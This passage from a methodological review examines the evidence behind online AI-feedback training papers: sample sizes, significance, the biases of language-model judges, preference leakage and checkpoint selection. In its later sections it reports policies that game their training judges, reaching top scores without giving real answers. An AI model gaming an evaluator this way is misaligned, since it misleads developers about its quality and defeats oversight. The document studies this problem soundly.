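The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the test would detect a real difference four times out of five. At p = 0.6, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 190 comparisons. At p = 0.56, the formula gives about 540 comparisons.

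Comparing two policies through a common baseline takes many more pairwise judgments than comparing them head to head, because both win rates are uncertain and the gap between them is usually smaller than the head-to-head margin. The table gives the number of judgments needed for each of the main results on direct and distilled RLAIF.

| Result | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Head-to-head on summaries, raw (60% against 50%) | 190 |
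| Head-to-head on summaries, length-adjusted (56% against 50%) | 540 |
| Summaries, through the baseline (74% against 68%) | 900 for each policy |
| Helpful dialogue, through the baseline (66% against 63%) | 4,000 for each policy |

Lee and colleagues' win rates probably rest on about 1,500 ratings each, three for every one of 500 items. Those ratings aren't independent, but the reported agreement between raters allows a rough correction. With three raters, a Kendall's W between 0.6 and 0.7 corresponds to an average correlation of (3W − 1)/2, or 0.4 to 0.55. If raters' choices are correlated to the same degree, dividing 1,500 by 1 + 2 × the correlation gives the equivalent of about 700 to 830 independent ratings.

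That is plenty of ratings for the raw head-to-head result and just enough for the adjusted one, although the regression adds uncertainty that the formula ignores. It is slightly too few to reliably detect a six-point gap when the policies are compared through the baseline, and far too few for the three-point gap on dialogue. These calculations don't account for variation between training runs, which more ratings of the same two policies can't reduce.

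Lee and colleagues reported significance tests for the raw summarization results, but not for the length-adjusted win rates or the dialogue gap between the direct and distilled policies.

Guo and colleagues reported neither significance tests nor sample sizes for their human evaluations, but the sizes can be inferred from their percentages. The smallest samples that reproduce them are 91 posts for summaries, 99 conversations for helpful dialogue and 78 for harmless dialogue, with 54 and 63 posts for the IPO and SLiC versions on summaries. These samples would be too small to settle a close contest, but even in the closest one, on helpful dialogue, the online policy won 58 conversations and lost 20, which is more than four standard errors from an even split.

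They don't report sample sizes for their automatic evaluations either. This matters less for the run with the fixed reward model, where the doubt is about the evaluator. That policy won less than 30% of the time against the OAIF policy, and about 50 comparisons are enough to tell 30% from 50%.

He et al. are the most open about uncertainty, with 1,000 test prompts and three training runs for each method. Some of the gaps between methods are too small to interpret given the variation between runs. On summaries, RLOO finished less than two points ahead of online DPO, whose result varied by about 1.5 points between runs.

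### Language models as evaluators

Gemini Pro, the evaluator for most of Guo and colleagues' automatic comparisons, agreed with humans on 69% of summary pairs, 72% of helpful dialogue pairs and 69% of harmless dialogue pairs. PaLM 2 L, the training judge, agreed with them on 73%, 69% and 70%. The researchers take these rates as support for using Gemini Pro. But agreement on stored pairs doesn't show whether an evaluator is fair to two particular policies, which depends on the kind of mistakes it makes.

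Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. An evaluator that is wrong on a random 31% of pairs would measure a true win rate of 70% as about 58%, and could never measure more than 69%, even if the true rate were 100%. With Gemini Pro as the judge, the OAIF policy won 82% of comparisons against RLAIF and 95% against the SFT baseline. So either those pairs were easier to judge than the stored ones, or some of Gemini Pro's mistakes consistently favoured the OAIF policy.

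Human ratings provide one good check on Gemini Pro's judgments. Gemini Pro preferred online DPO's summaries to offline DPO's 82% of the time, and human raters preferred them 78% of the time, with ties split evenly. The agreement is reassuring, but it may not extend to the policy trained online with the fixed reward model, because there are no human ratings of that policy. The offline policy was trained on human preferences between older models' summaries, while the fixed reward model was trained on PaLM 2 L's labels.

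Gemini Pro also used the training judge's prompt to evaluate summaries, which may have favoured the OAIF policy. For helpful dialogue, the evaluation prompt differed only in omitting the sentence against replies that continue the conversation on the user's behalf. The prompts for harmless dialogue differed more, since the training judge was asked to choose the more helpful and harmless response, while Gemini Pro was asked to identify the more harmful one.

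In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on a related model's output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned small "student" models on each one's responses. The three large models then judged the students. To calculate the leakage score, they averaged the win rate a judge gave its own student with the win rate another judge gave that student. The score is the percentage by which the first rate exceeds the average. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

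The score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judged students trained on their own responses. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were related models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from a different series by the same developer. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was about zero, so the effect wasn't universal.

Those students had learned by copying whole responses. When students were instead trained with DPO on the judges' pairwise verdicts, which is much closer to OAIF, the leakage score was only 5.2%. For a student with an average win rate of 50%, that means winning about 52.6% of comparisons under the related judge and 47.4% under the other. Leakage of that size couldn't turn a 50–50 result into a 70–30 split. But the students learned from one fixed set of pairs, while an OAIF policy may receive more than a million verdicts on its own responses, which gives it more opportunity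 to adapt to the judge's preferences.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues took human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a model such as Vicuna, which they class as a student of GPT-4, and asked GPT-4 to choose between them. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's response more often than it wrongly preferred the other one, by 17.8 points. Changing the prompt didn't help, but calibrating GPT-4's verdicts on a separate set of pairs cut the bias to 7.3 points. Researchers who must rely on an automatic evaluator could calibrate it the same way with a few hundred human ratings of their own policies.

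A policy's score from the judge that trained it can be misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 judges on scores from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. They trained policies against each judge with GRPO, then scored each policy on 1,000 new prompts with both its training judge and gpt-oss-120b. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge. When that judge scored without written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies eventually fell steeply, whether the judge had 1.7 billion or 14 billion parameters, though the decline came later with larger judges.

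Some of the supporting evidence in the earlier papers is weaker because the same model supplied the training rewards and judged the results. He and colleagues used Qwen2 72B for both when they tested their method's settings, such as the strength of the drift penalty. Guo and colleagues confirmed their training curves with PaLM 2 L, the OAIF policy's own judge. Both checks show that the policy learned what its judge rewarded, which was already likely.

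A separate, stronger evaluator isn't a complete safeguard either. Some of Liu and colleagues' policies got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and from GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, without giving real answers.

Liu and colleagues also used an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model as the judge, and the policy improved very little. This is weaker evidence against prompted judges than it appears, because the evaluation favoured the fine-tuned judges. The evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, had also supplied their training data. The creative-writing experiment with the Gold model favoured its trained judges in the same way.

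### Choosing the checkpoint

Policies can get worse as training continues, so a comparison also depends on which saved version the researchers pick. In Guo and colleagues' summarization runs, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, and online DPO overtook it after 4,000. For the human evaluation, they picked the best version of each policy by reading responses and checking Gemini Pro's win rates on a development set. This was fair to offline DPO because it excluded the later drop, but it also favoured versions that Gemini Pro, the main automatic evaluator, rated highly.

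Lee and colleagues chose among four high-reward versions of each policy using an unnamed off-the-shelf language model and their own reading of a dozen examples. A dozen examples can expose an obvious failure, but a win rate from 12 comparisons has a margin of error of about 28 points, so the choice probably depended mostly on the language model.

This step may have helped the distilled policy more than the direct one. A language model judge is separate from the reward model, so it can reject a version of the distilled policy that has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The direct policy's rewards already came from a prompted language model, so a second one may miss the same errors. If so, the distilled policy in the 60–40 comparison had already benefited from a prompted judge, and the true advantage of direct scoring could be larger than the raters' choices suggest.

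He et al. reported the best version of each policy, apparently chosen by win rate on the same 1,000 test prompts used for the final results. Choosing this way inflates the results, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. At a win rate of 80%, one run's score on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would score up to two points above its true win rate. Methods whose scores fluctuate more during training gain more from this, and two points is enough to reverse the order of RLOO and online DPO on summaries.

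Reporting the best version also hides how easily a policy can be overtrained. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with judges that gave no written reasoning peaked and then lost much of their gain, as did the policy trained with a thinking judge in the creative-writing study. Meanwhile, the scores from the judges used in training stayed high or kept rising. Without a reliable outside evaluator, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training. Comparing the final versions, or versions chosen on separate prompts by an evaluator with no other role in the experiment, would show which kind of reward is safer to train against for longer.
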